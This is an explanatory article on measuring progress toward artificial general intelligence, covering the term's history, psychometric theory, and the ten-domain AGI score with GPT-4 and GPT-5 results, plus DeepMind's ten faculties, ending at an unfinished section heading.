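# Measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence with a scorecard of cognitive domains

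## What AGI means and how human abilities are measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with the breadth and depth of human cognitive ability. There is no agreed test for it, and people often disagree about whether a given system qualifies. Some research groups have tried to narrow that disagreement with a scorecard, which consists of a list of cognitive abilities, tests for each, and a human standard for comparison. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores systems from 0 to 100% across ten domains, including reasoning, memory and visual processing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a different ten, which it calls faculties, and plots a system's result on each against the results of a sample of adults. Both papers borrow from psychology, where researchers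 have measured human mental abilities for more than a century.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper about the military dangers of molecular manufacturing. He meant systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Such a system had to be able to take over human work such as running a factory, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, but it did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious. Burnell and colleagues quote the definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it read more like a theory of the mind than it was.

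The people who made the term popular had not seen Gubrud's paper. In 2001 or 2002 (accounts differ), Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at or beyond the human level, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought the title was too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel liked that it echoed the "general factor" in intelligence research, though he concedes that no real intelligence is totally general.

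In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) used the term for research aimed directly at general intelligence, at a time when most of the field built specialised programs. Their definition combined some self-understanding and self-control with the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was built. Gubrud had focused on the work a machine could take over, while Goertzel and Pennachin focused on its versatility and ability to learn. People who use the term still divide roughly along these lines.

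Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 *Scientific American* article, that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, an AI well beyond the human level. But a system's generality is separate from its level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

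### Cognitive, economic and learning-based definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts definitions of AGI by what each counts as achieving it, into five groups plus a sceptical position that gives no yes-or-no verdict. Three broader groups are enough for reading a scorecard.

Cognitive definitions compare a system's abilities with a person's. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities. Their definition excludes physical skills and does not require one system to have the combined expertise of every educated person. Looser cognitive definitions, such as "better than humans", do not specify which humans or which tasks. Aguilera Briones points out that whoever makes the claim can then pick tasks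 that suit the system.

Some definitions of AGI are based on economic value. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR's *AGI*, a brief by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists blunter versions, including $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10%. These definitions are appealing because much of the interest in AGI comes from its effect on jobs. But economic value is not a cognitive property. A firm may replace a worker with a machine because the machine is cheap, and many human abilities have no labour market.

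Learning-based definitions set aside what a system can already do and ask how efficiently it picks up something new. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a known task, by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of training data. The resulting score reveals little about how the system would cope with a task nobody prepared it for. His definition therefore measures how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill, over a wide range of tasks, with allowance for how far each task departs from what the system has already met. Two systems with equal scores can differ greatly in intelligence on this account, if one needed a thousand times more practice. (Chollet designed a set of puzzles, ARC, to test for this.)

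Whether current systems count as AGI depends on which family of definitions is used. Aguilera Briones took the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against each of his groups of definitions using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions that require nothing more than performance on a chosen set of tasks. It failed under those based on psychological tests, graded levels of capability or skill acquisition, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence about replaced labour. One person did all the scoring, and AI systems have improved a good deal since, which would change individual verdicts, although the definitions would still measure different things.

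### How psychologists measure ability

Reasoning ability cannot be observed directly, so psychologists infer it from a test battery, a set of varied tasks that the test-taker has not practised. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built the first intelligence test in the early twentieth century to distinguish children with mental disabilities from children with behaviour problems.

A raw score means little by itself. If someone solves 31 puzzles out of 40, a psychologist compares that result with a norm sample, a large group chosen to represent some population, often people of the same age. Someone who did better than 84% of the sample is at the 84th percentile. IQ points express the same rank on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the 84th percentile is about 115. Because a percentile is a rank within a group, solving 31 puzzles could put someone at a high percentile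 among ten-year-olds but a low one among engineers. Burnell and colleagues apply this method to machines by calculating what share of a human sample a system outperforms.

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. A reasoning test written in difficult English has less construct validity because its scores partly reflect vocabulary.

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed unrelated. A correlation measures this tendency. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores have no linear relation, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. The table below uses invented data for a large group of people who took four tests.

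| | Vocabulary | General knowledge | Pattern puzzles | Number series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| General knowledge | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Number series | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |

Every correlation in the table is positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. The tests also form two clusters, verbal and puzzle, with stronger correlations within each cluster than between them.

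Factor analysis explains the correlations between test scores by assuming that a few unobserved variables, called factors, influence the scores. Each test has a loading on each factor, which is a number that measures how strongly the test score depends on that factor. If two tests share only one factor, their correlation equals the product of their loadings on it.

A single factor could not produce the whole table. With one factor, the correlation of vocabulary with general knowledge times that of pattern puzzles with number series would equal the correlation of vocabulary with pattern puzzles times that of general knowledge with number series, because both would be the product of the same four loadings. But the first product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the second is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

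Two factors fit the correlations better. Each verbal test has a loading of about 0.77 on a "verbal knowledge" factor, and each puzzle test has the same loading on a "reasoning" factor. Two tests in the same cluster then correlate at 0.77 × 0.77, which is about the required 0.6. For tests in different clusters to correlate at 0.3, the two factors must correlate at 0.5. An analyst can account for that correlation with a higher-level factor, called the general factor or *g*. If the two factors depend on *g* equally, each has a loading of about 0.71 on it.

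A simpler calculation, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variation between people. Every row in the invented table adds up to the same number, 2.2, so the best weighted sum captures 2.2 out of a total of 4, or 55%. For real test batteries given to people, the figure is typically 40 to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

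The statistical pattern called *g* is about as well established as any finding in psychology. Krakauer cites work in which separately built test batteries produced general factors that correlated above 0.95, and other work in which *g* predicted job performance, education and health. The cause of the pattern is less clear. Spearman suggested a kind of mental energy, and later researchers proposed neural efficiency or a particular brain network. Rival theories explain the pattern without a single cause. The correlations may all be positive because any two tests draw on some of the same small mental processes, or because abilities help one another grow during childhood, as when better reading leads to more knowledge.

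Psychologists and AI researchers also use the word "general" differently. In psychology it describes correlations across a population, where people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. In AI it usually means that one system can do many kinds of things. Nobody can calculate *g* from the scores of a single person or machine. Researchers have looked for a similar factor across many AI models, but this raises its own problems. Factor analysis also detects only abilities on which people vary. If nearly all healthy adults can do something equally well, that ability will hardly show in the correlations, even if machines do it badly.

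### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Hendrycks and colleagues base their score on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a map of human abilities that grew out of decades of factor analysis. It has the same structure as the invented example, with many more tests. The general factor is at the top. Below it are broad abilities, about eight in the summary in *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*, and below those are more than 80 narrow abilities. The tasks in this table are illustrations.

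| Broad ability | A narrow ability within it | A task that would call on it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Induction | Work out the rule behind 2, 6, 18 and continue the series |
| Comprehension and knowledge | Lexical knowledge | Explain what "reluctant" means |
| Learning efficiency | Associative memory | Study pairs of unrelated words, then recall the partner of each |
| Visual processing | Spatial scanning | Trace a path through a maze |
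| Processing speed | Perceptual speed | Cross out every 7 on a page of digits |

Raymond Cattell separated fluid ability, the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallized ability, which rests on acquired knowledge. John Horn added more abilities to the list. John Carroll, in a large survey of factor-analytic studies published in 1993, arrived at similar broad abilities and placed *g* above them. In *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, McGrew (2023) describes how the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the joint name, Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC), in 1999 for practical reasons, while two test batteries were in preparation. McGrew compares the result to an arranged marriage. Horn regarded *g* as a statistical abstraction, while Carroll thought it might reflect something biological, although he also wrote that it could be a "mathematical artifact".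 Both men came to dislike the impression that they had agreed, and McGrew now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural.

The number of broad abilities in the middle layer is also unsettled. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* reports that the original work listed eight to ten, that a recent version lists 17, three of them unconfirmed, and that there may be as many as 20. The theory therefore does not dictate that a scorecard have exactly ten domains.

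Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence and refer readers to Wasserman (2019) and to Canivez and Youngstrom (2019) for its strengths and limitations. Critics object that CHC classifies abilities without explaining them, that it makes few testable predictions, and that independent analyses do not always recover its structure. They also complain of circularity, because the developers of the Woodcock–Johnson battery built it around the theory and then used its data to confirm the theory.

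McGrew, who worked on those tests and co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, accepts that the charge had some force in the early years but considers it moot today. His best evidence is an analysis of six batteries and more than 3,900 people that supported the CHC classification of all but one of 66 tests. This shows that the theory fits data from more than one battery. But it is weaker independent confirmation than it looks because, as Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say, nearly all the major intelligence tests now follow CHC designs, explicitly or implicitly. Much of this dispute need not undermine a scorecard, which needs a broad list of reasonably well-separated abilities but does not depend on *g* being a real thing in the brain.

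### Why one benchmark is not enough

A person's score on one hard test helps predict their untested abilities. This is partly because of the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one cognitive test to do well on others. It is also because people have to learn their skills. No one is born knowing chess, as Chollet observes, so a strong player must have used some general capacity to learn it, and could have used the same capacity to learn other things. A chess program may have reached the same strength by a method that would not help with any other task. Chollet concludes that skill at any one task cannot demonstrate intelligence, unless the task itself consists of acquiring new skills across a broad range.

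A larger benchmark does not automatically fix this, since ten thousand exam questions on fifty subjects may still test mostly stored knowledge. Scorecard builders start from a list of abilities, look for tests of each, including those at which current systems do badly, and report the results separately. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories, a weakness that a mathematics benchmark would not have revealed.

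Chollet's objection still applies to a scorecard if developers know the tasks in advance, because they can prepare a system for each one and the scorecard then becomes a list of practised skills. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private test items that the system has never seen, checked by an independent third party. Chollet would go further, treating the psychologists' list of abilities as inspiration at most and dropping acquired abilities such as reading and writing, because a system that learns efficiently could pick those up anyway. Three of the ten domains in the Hendrycks score (general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) consist largely of acquired abilities.

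## The ten-domain AGI score and how it is calculated

Hendrycks and colleagues calculate an AGI score by assigning 10 points to each of ten cognitive domains and dividing those points among narrower abilities. Each ability has sample tasks and often pass marks. A system with all 100 points is an AGI by their definition. When they published the scheme in October 2025, they scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%.

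The definition refers to a "well-educated adult", but according to Hendrycks and colleagues, a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything the tasks cover, which is a good deal more than having a college degree. Full marks in mathematics, for example, require competition-level algebra and multivariable calculus. Other items only require matching the average well-educated adult, so the human standard varies by item.

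### The ten domains

| Domain | Abilities and their points | A sample task |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Commonsense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | Describe the end of the Cold War |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading comprehension 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | Find the typos in a document |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | Work out the chance that an airline has overbooked a small plane |
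| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | Plan a 14-day trip to three cities with few direct flights |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, images and video 4, combinations of these 2 | Answer questions about a film just watched |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, stories and events 3, exact recall 3 | Reproduce a phone number after 48 hours of other experience |
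| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | Trace a path to the centre of a maze |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, musical judgment 1 | Repeat a drum rhythm |
| Speed | Ten abilities worth 1 each, such as reading speed and reaction time | Close all the tabs in a browser window |

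Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know or believe. One sample question is whether a shopper who picks up a can of Pringles is likely to know that the chips inside are mouldy. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

The list stays close to CHC theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares it with McGrew's older list of 16 broad abilities, and treats the ten domains as what remains after removing six that are mostly sensory or physical, such as smell, touch and bodily movement. The removal is not quite complete, because Hendrycks and colleagues relate their speed domain partly to psychomotor speed and give one of its points for moving a mouse pointer. They do not assume that an AGI has a body, so the system may use a virtual mouse.

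McGrew's older list also treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as a single ability. Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two domains, so long-term memory is worth 20 of the 100 points. Merging the two and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 61%.

Social ability has no domain of its own. Theory of mind belongs to reasoning, recognising emotions in faces belongs to visual processing, and a question about whether people would be angry at a cruel act belongs to commonsense.

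Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and motor skill because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. They also leave out specialised know-how that is valuable mainly in the economy, and they do not offer the score as a predictor of automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also distinguish AGI from AI that could engineer a pandemic pathogen or run a cyber campaign against critical infrastructure. They note that such AI may arrive before or after AGI, so a low AGI score is not evidence that a system is harmless.

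Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights of 10 points because they have no basis for ranking one domain above another. In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning strongly predict performance on other cognitive tests, which would be a reason to give reasoning more points, but Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the correlation need not hold for AI systems. Aguilera Briones credits the scheme with fixing its domains in advance, because a system then cannot pass by excelling only in a few domains that favour it. But the adaptation of the tests and the choice of weights came later and are specific to AI, so the long research record behind CHC theory does not validate them.

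### How a system earns points

The four points for induction depend on Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles that show a grid of abstract figures with one missing. The test-taker has to find the rule behind the grid and pick the figure that completes it. Hendrycks and colleagues average a system's percentile relative to a human population across two private sets of these puzzles. They award up to two points for puzzles described in words and up to two for puzzles shown as pictures.

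| Average percentile | Points for the version in words | Points for the version in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Below the 50th | 0 | 0 |
| From the 50th to just below the 90th | 1 | 1 |
| 90th or above | 2 | 2 |

A system at the 95th percentile in words and the 30th in pictures would earn 2 + 0 = 2 points. A system at the 60th percentile in both would also earn 2 points (1 + 1), though its abilities are different.

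GPT-5 earned two of the four points. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), a companion article co-written by Adam Khoja, who also co-authored the paper, reports that leading models did worse than most people on the picture version but scored 15 to 40 points higher on the text version, beating most people. GPT-5 therefore probably earned both of its points on the text version. Khoja and Hiscott suspect that the weakness is in perception, not reasoning. As further evidence, they cite an engineer who enlarged some of Chollet's ARC puzzles without changing their logic and found that the models' performance dropped sharply.

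Most of general knowledge is measured with Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which are American school exams that students take for college-level credit. A system counts as proficient in a subject if it scores a 5, the top mark, which often corresponds to about the 80th percentile or better among those who take the exam. Science has three subjects: physics, chemistry and biology. Proficiency in one earns one point, and proficiency in two or all three earns the full two points, so a model could do very badly in chemistry and still get full marks for science. Social science, with five subjects, and history, with four, are scored the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues say they cap the points because they are looking for appreciable knowledge of a field and do not require every subject. The cap keeps the score from rewarding encyclopaedic knowledge, in which language models already far exceed any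 person.

Long-term storage has the strictest conditions. The tester presents some material, gives the system about 48 hours' worth of other experience, and then asks about the material in a new session, so that the system can't look back at the earlier text. The tester also disables external tools. The material may be a 3,000-word short story, a set of names and faces, a cipher or a limerick. For a set of 10 to 20 words, the system must recall at least 90% of the set, and at least 90% of the words it produces must have been in the set. With 20 words, a system could miss two and invent two and still pass. Some items run longer. One tests whether the system still uses the Oxford comma, without a reminder, a week after a user asked for it.

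To earn the four points for avoiding hallucinations, a model must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, without search. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) defines this rate as the share of questions that the model answers incorrectly. SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark described by Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, consists of short factual questions, each with one indisputable answer. Responses are graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model can avoid an error by admitting that it does not know. The questions were collected adversarially against GPT-4's responses, so GPT-4's failure on this item is unsurprising.

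GPT-5 was far from the limit. Its router sends each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length before answering. The table gives results for both models, and for a smaller version of the reasoning model, from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The last column gives the remainder.

| Model, without web access | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
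| gpt-5-thinking (slower reasoning model) | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| gpt-5-main (fast model) | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (smaller reasoning model) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The smallest model knows much less than the others but has the lowest hallucination rate, because it declined to answer about half the questions. On the questions it attempted, it was wrong 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the full reasoning model. A system that answered "I don't know" to every question would meet the 5% limit on its own, though a sensible grader would presumably not award the points.

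Several visual items are all or nothing. A system earns the two points for visual reasoning only if it scores above 80% on each of five benchmarks, which cover mental rotation, chart reading, clock reading and other skills. One of the five is SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning. On a subset of SPACE, Khoja and Hiscott report 43.8% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 70.8% for GPT-5 and 88.9% for the average person. GPT-5 closed more than half the gap to the human average but still received no points for visual reasoning. Perception has a similar rule. A system gets two points for proficiency at any one of five tasks and four for all five, so proficiency at a second, third or fourth task adds nothing.

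These steps make the score coarse. A model can improve a great deal without gaining a point, then gain several at once when it crosses a pass mark.

### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture (1 of 2) |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction (2 of 4), adaptation (0 of 1) |
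| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sound (0 of 2), images and video (1 of 4), combinations (1 of 2) |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Fluency (4 of 6), hallucinations (0 of 4) |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Perception (2 of 4), generation (2 of 3), reasoning (0 of 2), scanning (0 of 1) |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Voice (2 of 3), speech sounds, rhythm and musical judgment (0 of 1 each) |
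| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%, but Hendrycks and colleagues give 57% on the project's website. The difference is one point in working memory, for which the paper's summary table showed 5, although the separate results for text, sound, images and combinations add up to 4. In August 2026 the site still listed only these two models, so the scores show progress only up to 2025.

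GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Seven of those points came from reasoning, six from mathematics and four from reading and writing. In reading and writing, GPT-4 had struggled with tasks that depend on individual letters, such as counting the r's in "raspberry", and could not take in enough text at once to read long documents. GPT-5 overcame both problems. Ten points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because it could not process images or sound, and two came from working memory tasks that involve images. About two-fifths of the measured progress therefore came from giving the model new kinds of input and output. This counts as progress under a definition that includes perception, but it does not show that the model got better at thinking.

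Vision also counts for more than its nominal 10 points. It is needed for the picture version of the matrix puzzles, visual working memory, tasks that combine images with words or sound, naming objects in a slideshow and remembering a film, so at least 20 points depend on images. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the domains are interdependent and that many tasks test several abilities at once. A system can therefore lose points in several places because of one weakness. For example, Khoja and Hiscott put GPT-5's score at 59.7% on MindCube, which tests whether a system can keep track of a space seen from a few viewpoints. The point for spatial navigation, which falls under working memory, requires more than 90%.

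The zero for long-term storage is the most important score in the table. Both models were frozen after training, so conversations did not change them. GPT-5 could follow a long document closely but would retain nothing from it the next day. Khoja and Hiscott call this "amnesia" and consider it the only gap that needs a research breakthrough. They expect ordinary engineering to close the rest.

In the reasoning domain, the point for adaptation depends on passing the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as matching colour or shape, and is told only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning. To pass, the test-taker must make fewer than 15 errors in total. The task needs little knowledge and no long chain of deduction, but GPT-5 failed it despite earning full marks for calculus.

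The speed score did not improve from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system's speed with that of the average well-educated adult and count any time it spends "thinking" against it. Both models read, wrote and calculated faster than people, which earned each of them three points. GPT-4 could not do the tasks that involved images, sound or a mouse, and GPT-5 did them too slowly to earn points. Reasoning at length helps a model in mathematics but can lose it points for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, in which a router decides how long to reason, and Khoja and Hiscott observe that it sometimes reasoned at length about simple requests.

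### A specification graded by hand

Hendrycks and colleagues base the AGI score on specified tasks with examples, whereas a benchmark is usually a fixed set of questions marked automatically. Anyone can test a system on these tasks by hand and supplement the examples with the best evaluations available at the time. For some tasks, they name a benchmark and a pass mark. Reaching that mark is sometimes enough to earn the points, as with a score above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. More often, it is only a minimum requirement. For instance, a system must reach the human level of 87.5% on FANToM, a theory-of-mind test, but that result alone does not guarantee the two points.

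Defining the test by tasks rather than by fixed questions gives some protection against developers who prepare a system for a known test. Hendrycks and colleagues tell graders to rephrase questions or use similar new ones, and many of their pass marks count only if the result holds up under checks for memorisation. When a dataset leaks or becomes too easy, graders can also replace it without changing the definition.

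Graders may disagree about some of the scores. One point depends on whether a system can hold a conversation without long delays or too many interruptions, and others on whether it can draw a labelled elephant or make its voice sound natural. The storage tests call for 48 hours' "worth of experiences", and a grader has to decide how much material that means for a chatbot that can read a novel in seconds. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, writing that different people can publish their own estimates and readers can judge whether the grading was reasonable. But they report no study of how closely independent graders agree, and since their matrix puzzles are private, outsiders cannot repeat that part of the scoring exactly. A difference of two or three points between systems should not carry much weight if different people graded them.

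Aguilera Briones also points out that the definition leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. Almost every task in the scheme begins with a person setting a problem, so a system could in principle score 100% without ever choosing what to work on.

### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for a system's use of strengths in one domain to make up for severe weaknesses in another. They argue that these workarounds make AI look more general than it is and lead people to misjudge how far off AGI is.

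Their main example is the use of long context in place of memory. A model's context window is the amount of text it can consider at one time, and it serves as working memory. Since the model cannot store anything new, users load the window with what it needs to remember, such as a whole codebase or the record of earlier conversations. This works well for an afternoon's work, but the model has to process all the material again each time, which takes a lot of computation, and a very full window can overload its attention. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the method ultimately fails for tasks that depend on days or weeks of accumulated experience. As a possible remedy, they suggest a module that continually adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, to incorporate new experience.

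Search can stand in for recall in a similar way. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant documents and places them in the context window before the model answers. This reduces hallucinations and is sensible for most practical purposes, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that it conceals two weaknesses. The model cannot reliably recall facts it learned in training, and it has no store of its own experience that it can update. Retrieval helps with the first weakness, but they do not regard it as a substitute for such a store, even when the documents are private.

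This is why graders must switch off search for the hallucination and storage tests. But search stays on for current affairs, which is worth one point under general knowledge, presumably because a frozen model could not contain last week's news.

The LessWrong forum post *a bad definition of agi* questions why search counts as a contortion when chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, does not. Chain of thought also uses a strength, producing text, to make up for a weakness in logic. Yet GPT-5 took the test in Auto mode and would have reasoned this way on some questions. The post also objects more generally to switching off any part of a system. An intelligence made of several separable parts, each limited, could match a person as a whole and still fail a test that removes some of them.

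The objection is sound, because Hendrycks and colleagues never state a general criterion for what counts as a contortion. Heavy computation cannot be the criterion, since long reasoning requires it too. Their better argument is that long context stops working after enough days, whereas written reasoning solves the problems it is used for. But by that argument, an external memory that kept working for months would not be a contortion, and the ban on external tools would exclude it anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues give internet search as their example of such a tool and do not say whether a file of notes that the system keeps for itself would count. Up to ten points could depend on the answer. The ban makes sense for measuring what a model can do unaided, but an employer deciding what to delegate would care only whether the whole system remembers.

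### Language, weights and the total

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the scheme. Their examples are in English and assume an American setting. The history exams include a separate one for the United States, and in one popular culture item the test-taker hears the opening of "White Christmas" and must give the next word. A well-educated adult from Jakarta might lose points that a less educated one from Ohio would get. The knowledge tests also cover only some subjects, and the list of abilities leaves some out, such as bodily skill, which Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences counts as a form of intelligence.

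Some items do not closely match anything people do. Visual processing includes three points for generating images and short videos. Most people can picture a horse with eight legs, but they need tools and some drawing skill to show it to someone else. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this difference but keep the task as an indirect measure of imagination.

They also describe their weights as one of many reasonable configurations. The equal weights apply only between domains, so someone still has to choose how many points each ability within a domain is worth. In auditory processing, transcribing speech is worth four points and rhythm one, which helped GPT-5. It met the human standard for transcription on both clean and harder recordings, so four of its six points came from that one ability. If the domain's five abilities had been weighted equally, GPT-5 would have scored about three points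 instead of six.

The total can mislead because strength in one domain can hide a complete absence in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the same objection. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage. Its score would look close to human, but it would forget every conversation as soon as it ended. Adding up points also fits poorly with their comparison of the mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. By that comparison, a tenth point in mathematics would do little for a system that cannot form memories, yet it adds as much to the AGI score as the first point for memory. They recommend publishing the separate results for all ten domains, which they call the cognitive profile, alongside the total, although their abstract presents the two totals as a concrete measure of progress and of the distance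 left to AGI.

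## Other ways to divide general intelligence into abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which groups abilities by how people's test scores correlate. Google DeepMind's researchers instead combined findings from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) started from the abilities people use at work. A team of AI researchers and psychologists wrote scales for how much of each ability a task requires, so that they could place both tasks and systems on them. The resulting lists overlap a good deal, but their designers disagree about whether to include speed, creativity and physical skill.

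### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues describe eight basic faculties and two composite ones, problem solving and social cognition, which require several basic faculties at once. They divide each faculty into narrower abilities, some of which appear in the table.

| Faculty | What it covers | Some abilities within it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information | Judging depth, recognising a speaker, telling letters apart |
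| Generation | Producing outputs | Speech, computer control, tool use, internal thoughts |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring distractions, noticing unexpected changes |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Forming concepts, learning from rewards, learning by watching |
| Memory | Keeping information over time | Facts, events, skills, remembering to do something later |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction, induction, analogy, arithmetic |
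| Metacognition | Knowing and managing one's own thinking | Knowing one's limits, judging confidence, noticing errors |
| Executive functions | Directing thought and action toward goals | Planning, suppressing habits, switching tasks, working memory |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions in a particular field | Finding patterns in new problems, writing algorithms, scientific discovery |
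| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting and responding to others | Reading social cues, theory of mind, negotiation, persuasion |

The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues has no separate domain for attention or metacognition. Its nearest equivalent to metacognition is the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which reward a model for declining to answer when it should.

Burnell and colleagues classify some familiar abilities in unexpected ways. They place the ability to find patterns in novel problems, which CHC theorists call fluid reasoning, under problem solving rather than reasoning. They place working memory under executive functions because it combines memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. Arithmetic and basic algebra count as reasoning, but applying mathematics to a problem counts as problem solving. A system with one weakness could therefore do badly in several faculties,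 as it could in several domains of the AGI score.

The list of ten faculties is a hypothesis. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a significant weakness in any of them would fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. For example, a system that cannot plan would probably struggle with long projects. They acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate these links.

### Judging what a system does

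Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it accomplishes, not how. They therefore propose to measure how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately, instead of using psychologists' distinction between short-term and long-term memory. That distinction describes mechanisms in the human brain, and a machine may have nothing similar. They also prefer to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, so a built-in file of notes could count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues neither allow nor rule out such a file.

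The rule is hard to follow consistently. Burnell and colleagues write that "automatic pattern matching" would typically not count as reasoning, but a tester cannot tell from a correct answer alone whether a system reasoned or matched a pattern. Using unfamiliar problems makes pattern matching less likely to work, but the tester is then judging behaviour again. Burnell and colleagues also include internal thoughts under generation, though they concede that these may be impossible to evaluate.

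Their requirements for test tasks are more practical. Each task should isolate one ability, so that a failure points to a specific weakness. The test items should be kept private, and an independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. Difficulty should range from tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI to tasks at the limits of human ability.

The last requirement is that tasks vary in format, because quirks in a task's structure can raise or lower the scores of both people and machines. A test of one faculty should therefore mix multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones, text with images, and single questions with multi-step tasks.

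Isolating one ability is probably the hardest of these requirements to meet. A written planning problem also tests reading, and a long one tests memory. Varying the format helps, because a system that plans badly in text, pictures and games probably has a problem with planning. But a tester would still need to measure the other abilities each task requires.

### What the hackathon produced

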